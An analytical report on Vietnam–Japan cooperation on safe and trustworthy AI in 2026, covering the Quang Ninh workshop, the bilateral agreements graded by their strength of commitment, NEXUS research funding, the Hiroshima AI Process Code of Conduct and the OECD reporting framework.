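# Vietnam and Japan's cooperation on safe and trustworthy AI

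## What happened in October 2026

Vietnam and Japan cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC). Their joint work covers research, training, telecommunications and AI governance (the laws, standards, institutions and company procedures that determine how people build and use AI). Both countries also belong to the Friends Group of the Hiroshima AI Process. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 to develop common AI principles, and the Friends Group is the wider group of countries that support it.

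Two meetings in October 2026 brought this cooperation into the news. On 2 October the two ministers met in Tokyo. On 30 October officials, researchers and company representatives from both countries held a workshop in Quang Ninh, in northern Vietnam, on how to put principles for safe AI into practice. No public record indicates that either meeting produced a signed agreement on AI safety.

### The workshop in Quang Ninh

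The workshop took place on 30 October, the last day of Vietnam International Digital Week, a conference that began on 28 October. MOST organised the Week with the local government, the People's Committee of Quang Ninh. According to Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam's *Quảng Ninh đăng cai Tuần lễ Số Quốc tế Việt Nam 2026* (2026), the official theme combined smart connectivity, AI governance and "AI transformation", meaning the spread of AI through the economy and the state. About 500 delegates from nearly 30 countries attended the Week, Báo Ảnh Việt Nam reported in *越南国际数字周在广宁市开幕* (2026). No separate headcount for the Japanese workshop has appeared.

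Japan's workshop was one of several events at the Week, which also hosted a dialogue on 28 October about cooperation between regions to build AI capabilities, as Vietnam Investment Review reported in *Vietnam strengthens inter-regional cooperation on enhancing AI capabilities* (2026). MOST's leaders were also expected to hold bilateral meetings with foreign partners on the sidelines, according to Vietnam News' advance report, *Vietnam International Digital Week 2026 to take place in Quảng Ninh* (2026). The conference had already covered governance in 2025, when MOST made "AI Governance" the theme of the Ninh Binh edition, as VJST reported in *Vietnam International Digital Week 2025* (2025). Japan's workshop was therefore part of an annual event that MOST already uses to meet foreign partners. Such a session is fairly easy to arrange and commits neither side to anything afterwards.

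The workshop's theme was "From principles to action". The rest of its title referred to Vietnam–Japan cooperation on developing and applying safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to *Việt Nam* (2026), a report in the government newspaper Báo Chính phủ. Japan often uses those three adjectives in its AI diplomacy. MIC uses them to describe the purpose of the Friends Group. They also appear in the title of a January 2026 joint statement by Japan and the digital ministers of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, at a meeting hosted by Vietnam, according to MIC's *Results of the 5th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting with Japan* (2026).

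Nguyen Thi Ngoc Trang, acting head of MOST's National Institute for Digital Technologies and Digital Transformation, opened the day. She said Vietnam counts AI among the forces that will change how the state governs and how the economy grows. She argued that Vietnam should therefore build up its own technological capacity while widening international cooperation and learning from other countries' experience of governance. Her minister, Vu Hai Quan, had made much the same point at the Week's opening two days earlier, when he said that self-reliance does not mean being closed.

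Koizumi Hidechika, director for international affairs at MIC's Global Strategy Bureau, spoke for Japan in person. He argued that dialogue between the two countries helps turn principles of safe AI governance into concrete actions. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam, Japan step up cooperation on safe, trusted AI* (2026), he saw Vietnam's active part in the Friends Group and the turnout at the workshop as signs of a shared interest in safe and trustworthy AI. Teramura Yukio, MIC's assistant vice-minister for international affairs, joined online and outlined Japan's approach to AI governance, safety and risk management, and its efforts to work more closely with ASEAN.

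In the other talks, one of Trang's colleagues discussed strategic autonomy, a country's ability to make its own choices without depending on one foreign supplier or power, and Vietnamese companies described their own systems. Speakers also discussed risk management inside companies and how to assess whether an AI system is safe and reliable. These last topics were the closest the programme came to its theme, because an organisation can carry out an assessment. But the coverage lists them only as topics, without describing any test that the speakers compared or any result that one side offered the other. The three officials were just as general in their reported remarks, and none named a practice that either country would adopt.

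### From a principle to a rule

The workshop's theme rests on the distinction between principles and rules. A principle sets an aim but leaves open how to reach it, while a rule specifies what a particular party must do and usually the consequences of not doing it.

A real setting helps here. During a visit to Vietnam in January 2026 Hayashi Yoshimasa, then MIC's minister, went to see a hospital that was running a demonstration project in which AI helps to diagnose patients from medical images, according to MIC's *Results of Visit to the Socialist Republic of Viet Nam* (2026). Everyone involved could accept the principle that such a system should be safe and reliable. The supplier might take it to mean a good average score on old images, and the hospital might take it to mean that a doctor checks every result. They would agree on the principle and still do quite different things. A rule would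 settle the matter. It might require the supplier to test the system on images from local patients before first use and to hand the results to a named authority, with a fine for skipping the test. (The rule is invented for illustration, and neither government proposed it in October.)

Soft law consists of rules that governments endorse but that carry no legal penalty. A voluntary code can be as detailed as a statute, but no inspector can fine a company for ignoring it. The Friends Group is a form of soft law. MIC's *Supporters* page calls it "a voluntary framework of countries", so a discussion held under its name places no duty on companies in Vietnam or Japan. A duty would have to come from another source, such as a national law or a contract with a customer.

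"Action" here can mean at least two things. A government can write a principle into law, or a company can change its own procedures much sooner, for instance by refusing to release a product until a second team has tried to break it. The programme in Quang Ninh focused more on company action. That was sensible for a one-day workshop between officials who cannot legislate for each other's countries, but outsiders may find it hard to see what companies do as a result.

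### The ministries and the institute

Besides its work on AI, MIC oversees telecommunications, broadcasting and local government in Japan. Hayashi (2026), in a New Year's message, described himself as responsible for "a wide range of administrative areas". The ministry also handles much of the diplomacy around the Hiroshima AI Process. The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026, and MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* put the membership at 66 countries and regions, with 38 partner organisations. Within the ministry, Koizumi's Global Strategy Bureau deals with Vietnam from week to week, and one of its divisions is the contact point for MIC's public notices on its Vietnamese business.

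Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications was the partner of Japan's MIC until 1 March 2025, when the Vietnamese government merged it into MOST. One Vietnamese minister now handles both scientific research and digital policy. In Japan these belong to different ministries, so Quan needed more than one appointment in Tokyo.

Trang's institute is a smaller body, and there is little public information about its role. Its staff opened the workshop and gave the talk on national strategy. This suggests it is a policy research body rather than a regulator with power over companies.

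### The ministers' meeting in Tokyo

Quan's visit on 2 October was mostly about topics other than AI safety. The fullest account is a state news agency dispatch, which Le Courrier published as *Le Vietnam et le Japon élargissent leur coopération technologique* (2026).

Quan first met Seki Yoshihiro, Japan's minister of education, culture, sports, science and technology. Quan asked Japan to keep funding master's and doctoral scholarships in strategic technologies. Vietnam also proposed studying a "Mini Fab Lab" at the Vietnam–Japan University, a small workshop where students and researchers could make chips on an experimental scale. The two ministers discussed NEXUS, a Japanese programme that pays for joint research and exchange with Southeast Asian countries. Its work with Vietnam has so far concentrated on semiconductors and advanced training, and Quan wanted to extend it to AI, quantum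 technology and health. They agreed that the responsible agencies would continue the discussions and work out concrete forms of cooperation in these fields.

Quan then met Fujii Hisayuki, who was MIC minister by October. They discussed AI, digital infrastructure, training skilled workers, and coordinating information and communications policy. The agency's report covers the meeting in two sentences and mentions no decision.

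On the same day, Quan spoke at the Vietnam–Japan Digital Technology Forum, attended by more than 250 leaders of companies and technology organisations. Much of the forum was about how Vietnamese firms might move from doing outsourced work for Japanese clients to developing products with them. Quan proposed four lines of cooperation: modernising core technology systems, joint research and testing in areas such as AI, robotics and drones, training AI engineers to meet companies' needs, and bringing joint products to world markets. He also met the leadership of the University of Tokyo and visited the Japanese arm of FPT, a Vietnamese technology group. State radio presented the whole trip in similar terms, with education, science and technology in the headline of VOV's *Việt Nam và Nhật Bản thúc đẩy hợp tác giáo dục* (2026).

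By the end of the month, the official description of the Quan–Fujii meeting had come to include safe AI governance. Báo Chính phủ, in its report on the workshop, described the Tokyo talks as a basis for cooperation in that area, as well as in digital infrastructure and technology development. The agency's list of 2 October does not mention safe AI governance. It may have been part of "coordination of policy", in which case the two accounts agree. Or the organisers of the workshop, which was about safe AI, may have attributed that subject to a more general conversation. Only a record from one of the ministries could show which explanation is correct.

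No such record from MIC or MOST has turned up for either October meeting. MIC did write up Hayashi's January visit, and its *Results of APEC Digital AI Ministerial Meeting (TELMIN12)* (2026) lists talks between its vice-minister, Imagawa Takuo, and Quan at a meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers in July. But ministries do not write up every conversation, so the missing records are weak evidence about how much the October talks mattered. The earlier notes do show that contact at this level is routine. The army newspaper QDND reported that Quan's predecessor had also visited MIC's headquarters in 2025.

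### What the meetings produced

In October 2026, Vietnam and Japan held talks and exchanged practices. The coverage does not mention a new text on AI safety, a timetable for one, a budget or a joint body. This is some evidence that they signed nothing. When the two ministries signed a document in May 2026, MOST announced it under the headline *Viet Nam and Japan sign cooperation document to promote ICT* (2026). The headlines on the October workshop mention only plans to "step up" or "promote" cooperation, and a government newspaper would be unlikely to leave a signing out of its headline.

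Báo Chính phủ reported in Vietnamese that Koizumi praised the bilateral dialogue "mechanism", a word that might refer to a standing forum with regular sessions. Tuoi Tre News wrote only "bilateral dialogue" in English, and no account names such a forum or its members, so the word is weak evidence that one exists. The nearest thing to an agreed next step came from Quan's meeting with Seki, and it concerned research, not the safety of AI systems.

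The October meetings took place under an existing agreement between the two ministries, a memorandum of cooperation on information and communications technology and digital transformation from May 2026. MIC's *Signing of Memorandum of Cooperation* (2026) includes AI governance among the memorandum's areas, along with large language models and mobile networks. A declaration by the two countries' leaders, which VTV published as *Tuyên bố tầm nhìn chung Việt Nam* (2026), followed on 9 November.

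Japan has gone further with the Philippines than with Vietnam. In 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and its Philippine counterpart signed a joint declaration of intent solely on AI cooperation. The declaration is also soft law and may have little effect, but it gives officials a named document to report against, which the October talks with Vietnam did not.

In June, Quan told Japan's ambassador, Ito Naoki, that joint programmes in science and technology should aim at long-term, specific goals and substantive outcomes, according to MOST's *Viet Nam, Japan expand research cooperation and young talent exchange* (2026). He added that security and safety were Vietnam's top priorities in AI and 5G mobile networks. Nobody has published any specific goals from the workshop.

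Nearly all of the coverage comes from official or state-linked media, so there may be more to the meetings than the press reported. The two main reports on the workshop are not independent. Tuoi Tre News credits *Vietnam Government News* for its information, and both it and Báo Chính phủ use the organisers' photographs. The account of 2 October comes from the state news agency. Such reporting is dependable on dates, titles and what officials wanted on record, but much less useful for finding out whether the Japanese side asked for something and did not get it, what the companies disagreed about, or who will pay for the next meeting.

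## What the two governments have promised each other

The October meetings were talks, the loosest form of cooperation between governments. Vietnam and Japan also have joint declarations, a memorandum and a jointly funded research programme, and AI comes up in each. Most of what the two governments have promised concerns research, training and aid. The firmest public commitment on AI governance is one item in the May 2026 memorandum between MIC and MOST.

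### A scale of commitment

One way to rank promises between states is to ask what it would cost a government to walk away.

Discussing a subject in talks commits a government to almost nothing, because a minister can raise it once and never return to it. A declaration of intent commits it a little more, because the leaders have published a text that the other side can quote back to them at the next summit. In these declarations, leaders typically "agree to promote" something or "express willingness" to do it. In a signed memorandum, particular ministries or agencies undertake to work on listed subjects. It usually has no legal force, but it gives officials a mandate and makes somebody responsible for progress. A funded programme has a budget, selected projects and researchers whose jobs depend on it, so ending it early hurts people who will complain. A treaty binds the states themselves under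 international law.

The order works well enough for sorting the AI items, though it is imperfect. A funded programme may be based on nothing stronger than a memorandum, and many treaties have no budget.

| AI item | Date | Grade | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring cooperation on AI | April 2025 | Declared intent | Nothing specific |
| MIC–MOST cooperation, including AI governance | May 2026 | Signed memorandum | Two responsible ministries |
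| Language models and industry models | May 2026 | Declared intent | Japanese offer of computing power and know-how, no quantities |
| AI transport platform | May 2026 | Funded programme, at the selection stage | One project between two universities |
| Secure AI chip | May 2026 | Funded programme | One of five joint chip projects |
| Aid package covering AI | September 2026 | Talks | 50 billion yen, proposed only |
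| Workshop on safe and trustworthy AI | October 2026 | Talks | No published follow-up |
| Aid for AI and semiconductors | November 2026 | Declared intent | No sum |
| AI in maritime monitoring | November 2026 | Declared intent | No sum or project |
| Joint AI research under NEXUS | November 2026 | Declared intent | An existing programme, no number of projects |
| Help towards 100 AI doctorates | November 2026 | Declared intent | A Vietnamese target, no Japanese share |

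Vietnam and Japan have made no treaty commitments on AI, though they do use treaties for other subjects. They signed an agreement on transferring defence equipment and technology in 2021, and in November 2026 they decided to open preliminary talks on a binding consular agreement, which would require them to notify each other's consulates in every case.

### From the 2023 partnership to the May 2026 list

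The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Statement on the Elevation of the Japan-Viet Nam Relations* (2023) dates from a visit to Japan by Vo Van Thuong, then Vietnam's president, on 27–30 November 2023. He and Kishida Fumio, then Japan's prime minister, raised relations to a "Comprehensive Strategic Partnership", the top rank in Vietnamese diplomacy. The statement is a declaration of intent, and officials have used it ever since as a basis for taking up new subjects. The 2026 documents on AI cite the statement's part on economic ties and economic security, meaning the protection of essential supplies and technologies.

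AI entered slowly. In April 2025 Ishiba Shigeru, who was then Japan's prime minister, visited Hanoi and agreed with his counterpart, Pham Minh Chinh, to make science, technology, innovation and digital transformation a new pillar of the relationship. In the joint press release, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published, they undertook only to look into possible cooperation on AI and quantum technology. They were much more definite about semiconductors. Vietnam wanted 500 people with doctorates in the field, and Japan agreed to take in about 250 Vietnamese doctoral students through NEXUS. (The Japanese wording gives a cumulative count, so a student who goes twice may count twice.)

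Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, met her Vietnamese counterpart, Le Minh Hung, in Hanoi on 2 May 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Japan-Viet Nam Summit Meeting*, they named AI as one of the "new priority areas" of cooperation, together with energy, critical minerals, semiconductors and space. They also welcomed the memorandum between MIC and MOST and agreed to work towards AI models that reflect Vietnam's language and culture. *Japan-Viet Nam Summit Meeting and Luncheon*, the same office's summary of Takaichi's next meeting, with Vietnam's president and Communist Party general secretary, To Lam, mentions AI only once, in the list of priority areas.

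Takaichi and Hung also issued a list of priority items on technology and economic security, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan published in full. It has four items on AI:

- The two countries will pursue concrete AI cooperation through the Japan–ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative, a regional framework.
- Japan is ready to supply computing resources, knowledge and development know-how for joint work on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) in Asian languages, and on AI models for particular industries.
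- Japan will support training and exchange in AI through official development assistance (ODA), meaning government aid in grants, loans and technical help, and through links between companies, universities and the state.
- Hiroshima University and Hanoi University of Science and Technology will run a joint research project on an AI-driven transport platform.

The leaders recorded a decision to adopt the transport project, but on computing resources they recorded that Japan "is ready" to help, without saying how much, for whom or from when. None of the four promises concerns safety or governance. The ministries' memorandum appears in the leaders' list from the same visit under science and technology, where the only field they single out is telecommunications. They don't mention AI governance, which MIC counts among the memorandum's areas.

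The two sides signed or exchanged six documents on that visit. Two were loan agreements, one for disaster-resilient rural development and one for climate adaptation works in the northern uplands. In a third, the space agencies agreed to exchange satellite data. The other three were memoranda on irrigation and drainage, carbon credits, and information technology. AI therefore came under the information technology memorandum, one of the softer documents.

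### How NEXUS works

NEXUS stands for Networked Exchange, United Strength for Stronger Partnerships between Japan and ASEAN, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's report on the May summit. The Japan Science and Technology Agency runs it. The Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam (2026) put NEXUS's budget at an estimated US$100 million for 2024–2029. That money is for cooperation with ASEAN as a whole, and nobody has published Vietnam's share.

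NEXUS supports joint research through calls for proposals. The two sides open a call on an agreed subject, teams with members in both countries apply, and the two governments jointly fund the projects they select. The programme also pays for people to move between the two countries. VOV's *New momentum for Vietnam-Japan cooperation in semiconductor and science* (October 2025) reported a pledge to send 60 doctoral researchers for joint studies.

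The first Vietnamese call produced five projects, all on semiconductors. Their subjects are:

- three-dimensional circuits that stack one type of transistor on top of another
- materials in which electrons move faster, for better transistors
- materials for sensors and renewable energy
- power electronics, using materials that tolerate higher voltages than silicon
- a secure "system-on-chip" for AI, meaning a whole computing system on one piece of silicon, built on RISC-V, an open design standard.

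Of the projects the two countries are known to fund together, the chip project is the closest to AI safety, but it is still only loosely related to it. Chip security normally means that an attacker cannot tamper with the chip or read its secrets, which does not ensure that a diagnostic model running on the chip has been well tested.

VietnamPlus' *Vietnamese, Japanese PMs meet with press after talks* reported that Hung welcomed the launch of 15 jointly funded semiconductor projects after the May summit, but in November Takaichi announced six. The priority list explains most of the gap. In May the two governments had agreed to support five projects from the first call and expected "up to ten" from a second. The figure of 15 combined those five with the maximum expected from the second call.

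The six projects probably came from the second call. Takaichi said the two sides had selected them "this time", which suggests they are new, and six is within the limit of ten. That would bring the total to eleven. She did not name them, however, so they could be the original five plus one more. Either total is below 15, but neither breaks a promise, because "up to ten" set a maximum and MOST was already talking in September about expanding the joint funding in 2027.

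### Extending NEXUS to AI

Vietnam has asked for AI research under NEXUS at least twice. On 3 September MOST's deputy minister, Le Xuan Dinh, met members of the Japanese parliament's committee on education and science. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology of Viet Nam's *Viet Nam and Japan promote cooperation in semiconductors, ai, and strategic technologies* (2026), he asked for an annual NEXUS programme covering more subjects, including AI, advanced materials, renewable energy and biomedicine. He also wanted Japan to keep supporting large language models in Vietnamese and "sovereign AI", which broadly means AI that a country controls itself. On 2 October Quan asked Seki, the Japanese science minister, to include AI research in NEXUS.

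Five weeks later, on 9 November, Takaichi said that Japan planned to carry out international joint research on AI through NEXUS, according to her remarks as published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan. She gave no budget, date or number of projects, and did not mention an annual programme. Vietnam's request may not have led to the plan, which could have been in preparation for months. Still, Vietnam made a specific request through a funded channel and got a public reply from the prime minister.

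In the same remarks, Takaichi said Japan would contribute to the Vietnamese government's goal of training 100 people to doctoral level in AI. Neither the number Japan will train nor the topics of the doctorates are settled. Japan had offered places equal to half of Vietnam's target for semiconductors, so a comparable offer on AI would be about 50 places, but nobody has promised that.

### The Joint Vision Statement of 9 November

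Takaichi made these remarks during To Lam's visit to Japan on 8–11 November, when the two leaders adopted a Joint Vision Statement, a declaration of intent. Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam, Japan issue Joint Vision Statement* (2026) contains an English translation, and Báo Ảnh Việt Nam published the Japanese text. The statement's subtitle lists strategic autonomy, high-quality growth and resilience among the partnership's aims.

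In paragraph 9 the leaders set out four pillars of economic cooperation:

1. science, technology and innovation
2. education, training and the development of skilled workers
3. the integration of production and supply chains
4. finance, investment and development aid.

AI could fit under any of them. Paragraph 10, on aid, mentions AI directly. The leaders expressed willingness to promote ODA "for a new era" in fields such as AI, semiconductors and energy security, and to encourage large, high-quality infrastructure projects in Vietnam. They also welcomed a newly signed agreement that should make Japanese grants easier to carry out, and agreed to start new grant projects soon. The grant agreement is the firm part of the paragraph and may eventually help an AI project, but the leaders did not name one.

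The two governments did not give a sum in that paragraph either. *Vietnam and Japan urged a "shift" in technology cooperation* (Ha, 2026) reports that Quan had spoken in September of a proposed ODA framework of 50 billion yen for digital transformation, green transition and AI. At 150 yen to the dollar, that is about US$330 million, more than three times the whole NEXUS budget. Quan presented it alongside the signed memorandum and the five funded chip projects as part of the foundation for future work. Unlike them, it is still a proposal that could shrink or be dropped, and it has no published split between AI and the other two purposes.

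In paragraph 16, the leaders agreed to exchange policies, laws and experience in managing the sea. They also agreed to cooperate on sharing information, applying AI and other advanced technology, and improving maritime domain awareness, which means knowing which vessels are at sea and what they are doing. AI might, for example, search satellite images and flag a ship that has switched off its tracking signal. Japan already supports Vietnam's coast guard with loans and training, which the leaders welcomed in paragraph 8, so this use of AI may get funding and users sooner than most.

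A false alarm from such a system could send a patrol boat after an ordinary fishing crew, in waters where several states already watch each other closely. The exchange of laws and experience could cover how to test the system and who checks its alarms before anyone acts on them, but the leaders did not include this in the paragraph.

Only these two of the statement's first nineteen paragraphs, which cover diplomacy, defence and much of the economic agenda, mention AI. Neither mentions AI safety, AI governance or the Hiroshima AI Process, though later paragraphs could. Takaichi did not mention any of the three in her remarks to the press that evening either, and spoke about AI only in connection with research and doctorates.

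### Is the safety part mostly words?

Vietnam and Japan's plans for research and training are more detailed than their plans for safety. Research and training have an agency in charge, an estimated budget, five projects with known subjects, six more announced, and hundreds of places for doctoral students. Safety has a workshop and an item in a memorandum, with no figures attached. Governments tend to put numbers on what they care about, so a sceptic would say that safety matters less to them.

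However, money alone is an unfair measure, because a serious safety commitment could cost very little. Chip research needs laboratories and expensive equipment, whereas two regulators may only have to pay for some flights and translation to agree on how to report an accident. Detail is a better guide, because parties that have worked something out can easily describe it.

The two governments' promises on AI safety are less detailed than their promises on fruit. In April 2025 the two prime ministers agreed to speed up expert talks on plant-health measures, so that Japan could sell grapes to Vietnam and Vietnam could sell pomelos to Japan. In May 2026 they agreed to speed up the opening of both markets. By November the technical talks were nearly finished, and the leaders expected exports to begin next season. Outsiders will be able to check whether those exports begin, but the two governments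 have published nothing on AI safety that can be checked in the same way.

Defenders of the present approach can argue that the fruit example supports them, because the experts had to agree on plant-health measures before the leaders could promise a season. A binding commitment on AI written too early would likewise be either empty or wrong. To accept each other's safety tests, for example, each country would need to know what the other's testers do, which failures they look for, and whether a test designed in Japanese still works in Vietnamese. Officials and companies learn this by comparing practice, which was the declared purpose of the workshop in Quang Ninh. Cooperation on semiconductors also began with general undertakings and later moved to selected projects.

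A bilateral list may leave safety out simply because Japan pursues much of its work on AI principles through the Friends Group. MIC and MOST also have a forum for further discussion. MOST said in September that a Vietnam–Japan joint working group on information and communications technology would meet in late October "to advance specific cooperative programs". This group may be the dialogue "mechanism" that Koizumi praised at the workshop, although MOST did not mention AI governance as part of the group's work.

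The defence is right about the order of the steps but less convincing on whether the first is under way. The fruit experts had a defined problem and an intended result, and the semiconductor researchers had a funded call for proposals. The two governments have not said what their shared practice on AI safety is supposed to lead to, so it is hard to tell whether they are preparing slowly or not at all. On the public record, the sceptic's argument is stronger for now, but it would not take much to change that, and one jointly published test of a Vietnamese-language model would do more than another declaration.

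The AI research planned under NEXUS is an obvious source of funding for safety work. If the first call invites work on testing and reliability as well as on new applications, safety will have a budget for the first time, and some of the 100 doctorates could go to people who know how to find where a model fails.

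## What the Hiroshima AI Process asks of its members

The workshop in Quang Ninh took place under the Friends Group, so the principles its speakers wanted to put into action are those of the Hiroshima AI Process. The Process involves almost no commitments for the Vietnamese and Japanese governments. Its texts are mainly for the companies and other organisations that develop AI, which are free to ignore them.

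### How the process began

G7 leaders launched the Process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, when generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) was spreading quickly. In October the leaders welcomed its two main texts: the Guiding Principles, which state aims, and the Code of Conduct, which sets out actions (G7, 2023). The G7's digital ministers adopted both in December as part of a wider policy package. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa) called the package "a promising signal of international alignment".

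The texts took about five months to produce, and setting up a way to follow them up took another sixteen. In March 2024 G7 ministers committed to developing ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). (HAIP is short for Hiroshima AI Process.) The ministers turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that works on economic policy and standards. The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations in the summer of 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot*, and launched the finished version in February 2025.

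On 20 October 2026, ten days before the workshop, G7 ministers met online to discuss the security of the most capable models. According to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026), the chair's statement covers misuse by criminals and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The ministers wanted a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and they named the Hiroshima reporting framework among existing work they could use. They considered a new high-level group but did not decide to create one. Fujii, the MIC minister who had met Quan earlier that month, offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values around the world. That offer helps explain why MIC would send an official to Quang Ninh.

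The two texts apply to different groups. In October 2023 the title of the Guiding Principles referred only to organisations that develop advanced AI systems. According to Bogen and colleagues, the principles adopted in December apply to all "AI actors" and cover design, development, deployment and use. The Code is for developers. The G7 uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most advanced generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that other people can adapt to many tasks. The Principles therefore apply to a Vietnamese bank that buys a chatbot, while both texts apply to the company that trained the underlying model.

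Neither the Code nor the reporting framework is legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices*. Japan's domestic guidelines for business are also voluntary, but Vietnam's legislation contains binding duties.

### The Code's eleven actions

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* builds on the Guiding Principles and lists 11 actions. The wording varies in strength, since developers "should" do some things and "are encouraged" to do others, often only "as appropriate".

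Testing comes first, in Action 1. Developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and especially before they release it. They should combine their own tests with independent outside ones, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points in development. Developers should also keep records, so that someone can later trace the data and decisions behind the system. The G7 names seven kinds of risk to look for:

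- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- dangers to health and safety, for example from a system that can control machinery
- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of the law, including privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
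- a chain reaction that could harm a whole city, field of activity or community.

This is the most concrete part of the Code, but the G7 did not define an acceptable test result. A developer can test for all seven, find a serious problem, decide for itself that it has done enough about it, and still claim to have followed Action 1.

Actions 2 and 4 cover monitoring and incident reporting. After release, developers should watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse, and act on what they find. The G7 suggests that they reward outsiders who report flaws responsibly. Developers should also work towards sharing information responsibly with one another, governments, researchers and the public. This information includes test reports, dangerous capabilities (whether intended or not) and attempts to get round safeguards. The Code does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting one or designate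 an office to receive reports.

Action 6 covers security. The main worry is theft, particularly of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has, in effect, copied the model. Developers should store weights in a secure place with limited access, run a programme to detect threats from their own staff, and review their defences regularly.

Three actions concern transparency. Under Action 3, developers should publish a report on every significant new release, covering what the system can do, where it fails, which uses are inappropriate and what the red-teaming found. Under Action 5, they should disclose their policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and train staff to follow them. Action 7 covers watermarks and similar techniques that let people recognise AI-generated content. The mark should identify the model or service that made the content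 but need not identify the user. The G7 limited this action to what is "technically feasible", which gives developers considerable discretion.

Developers should prioritize research that reduces risks (Action 8) and systems that address problems in areas such as climate change, health and education (Action 9). They should also help develop international technical standards (Action 10). Action 9 is the only action that concerns what a company chooses to build rather than how safely it builds it.

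The last action, Action 11, covers data protection and has some of the softest wording. The G7 encourages developers to limit bias by managing the quality of their training data, to stop systems from revealing confidential information, and to respect privacy and copyright. The action's firmest sentence, that organisations should comply with the law, adds no new obligation.

The Code uses "must" only once, to say that governments must meet their existing obligations under international human rights law. The G7 also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "undermine democratic values". Vietnam, a one-party state, could interpret that phrase quite differently from Japan, and the Process does not require the two governments to agree on an interpretation.

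### The Friends Group and Vietnam's place in it

Prime Minister Kishida announced the Friends Group in Paris in May 2024. It initially had 49 countries and regions, Newsday reported. The timeline on MIC's *News & Updates* page lists Vietnam's accession under 2 December 2024. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025, according to MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025). By August 2026 the group had 69 countries plus the European Union, 春夏冬 reported from MIC's list. The Partners' Community, for companies and international organisations that support the group, had 52 members in October.

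Joining requires very little of a government. MIC describes the members as countries "supporting the spirit" of the Process. The group's published documents don't require members to pay a fee, legislate or report, and members face no consequence for doing nothing.

The group has met in person twice, both times in Tokyo. According to MIC, 34 of the group's then 66 members took part in the March 2026 meeting. Nine countries sent someone of ministerial rank, including four from Southeast Asia (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos and Malaysia). Vietnam did not, though it may have sent lower-ranking officials.

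At that meeting the members announced a plan for the following year, which they will "work on" voluntarily (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The plan is mostly a list of projects that members and partners offered to run. Thailand's foreign ministry is organising a workshop to try out an OECD policy toolkit with Southeast Asian participants. Singapore's digital regulator and MIC are comparing the Code with ASEAN's guide to AI governance, which could show companies in Vietnam where the same paperwork would serve for both. The World Bank and MIC are offering courses in Japan for officials from member countries.

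No Vietnamese body leads any of the projects, which is slightly at odds with Koizumi's praise, at the Quang Ninh workshop, for Vietnam's active part in the group. But the plan also includes seminars and roundtables for sharing knowledge, with MIC among the leaders, and the workshop fits that description well. Hosting an event is a real but modest contribution. Thailand and Singapore have taken on work that should produce something lasting, such as a tested toolkit or a published comparison.

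### How the reporting framework works

The reporting framework is the only part of the Process that regularly produces evidence of what organisations do. Its questionnaire follows the Code's 11 actions. The first version had 39 open questions in seven sections, ranging from how an organisation identifies risks to how it helps the public understand AI. The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form for small companies and new material on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

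Reporting works like this:

1. The organisation checks that it qualifies. According to the OECD, it must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, or that has adhered to the OECD's Recommendation on AI.
2. It identifies its role. Version 2.0 separates organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, so that each can concentrate on the relevant questions.
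3. It answers every question and attests that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the country is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links open. They do not check whether the answers are true.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full. If the organisation has also committed to the Code, it gets a place on a "HAIP Brand" web page, which the OECD treats as neither an endorsement nor a certificate.
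6. The organisation reports again within 12 months. The OECD may ask for an extra report in between.

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the only sanction is removal from the brand page. The OECD may remove an organisation that reports late, ignores a request for an extra report, knowingly gives inaccurate information or acts inconsistently with what it reported.

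At the end of November 2026 the OECD had 60 reports on its public list, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. It published 31 of the 2026 reports together on 2 October. Organisations from nine countries filed reports in 2026, with ten from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States, four from Canada, two from South Korea and one each from Germany, India, Luxembourg and Romania. The reporting organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, a Paris transport operator and a South Korean preparatory school. The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced models, but the framework is open to a much wider range of organisations.

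The number of reports grew from 25 to 35, even though at least eight organisations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by the end of November, more than a year after their previous reports. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 had done so six months later. The French developer Mistral AI was among those that had not. The organisations that have not reported may be late rather than dropping out, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

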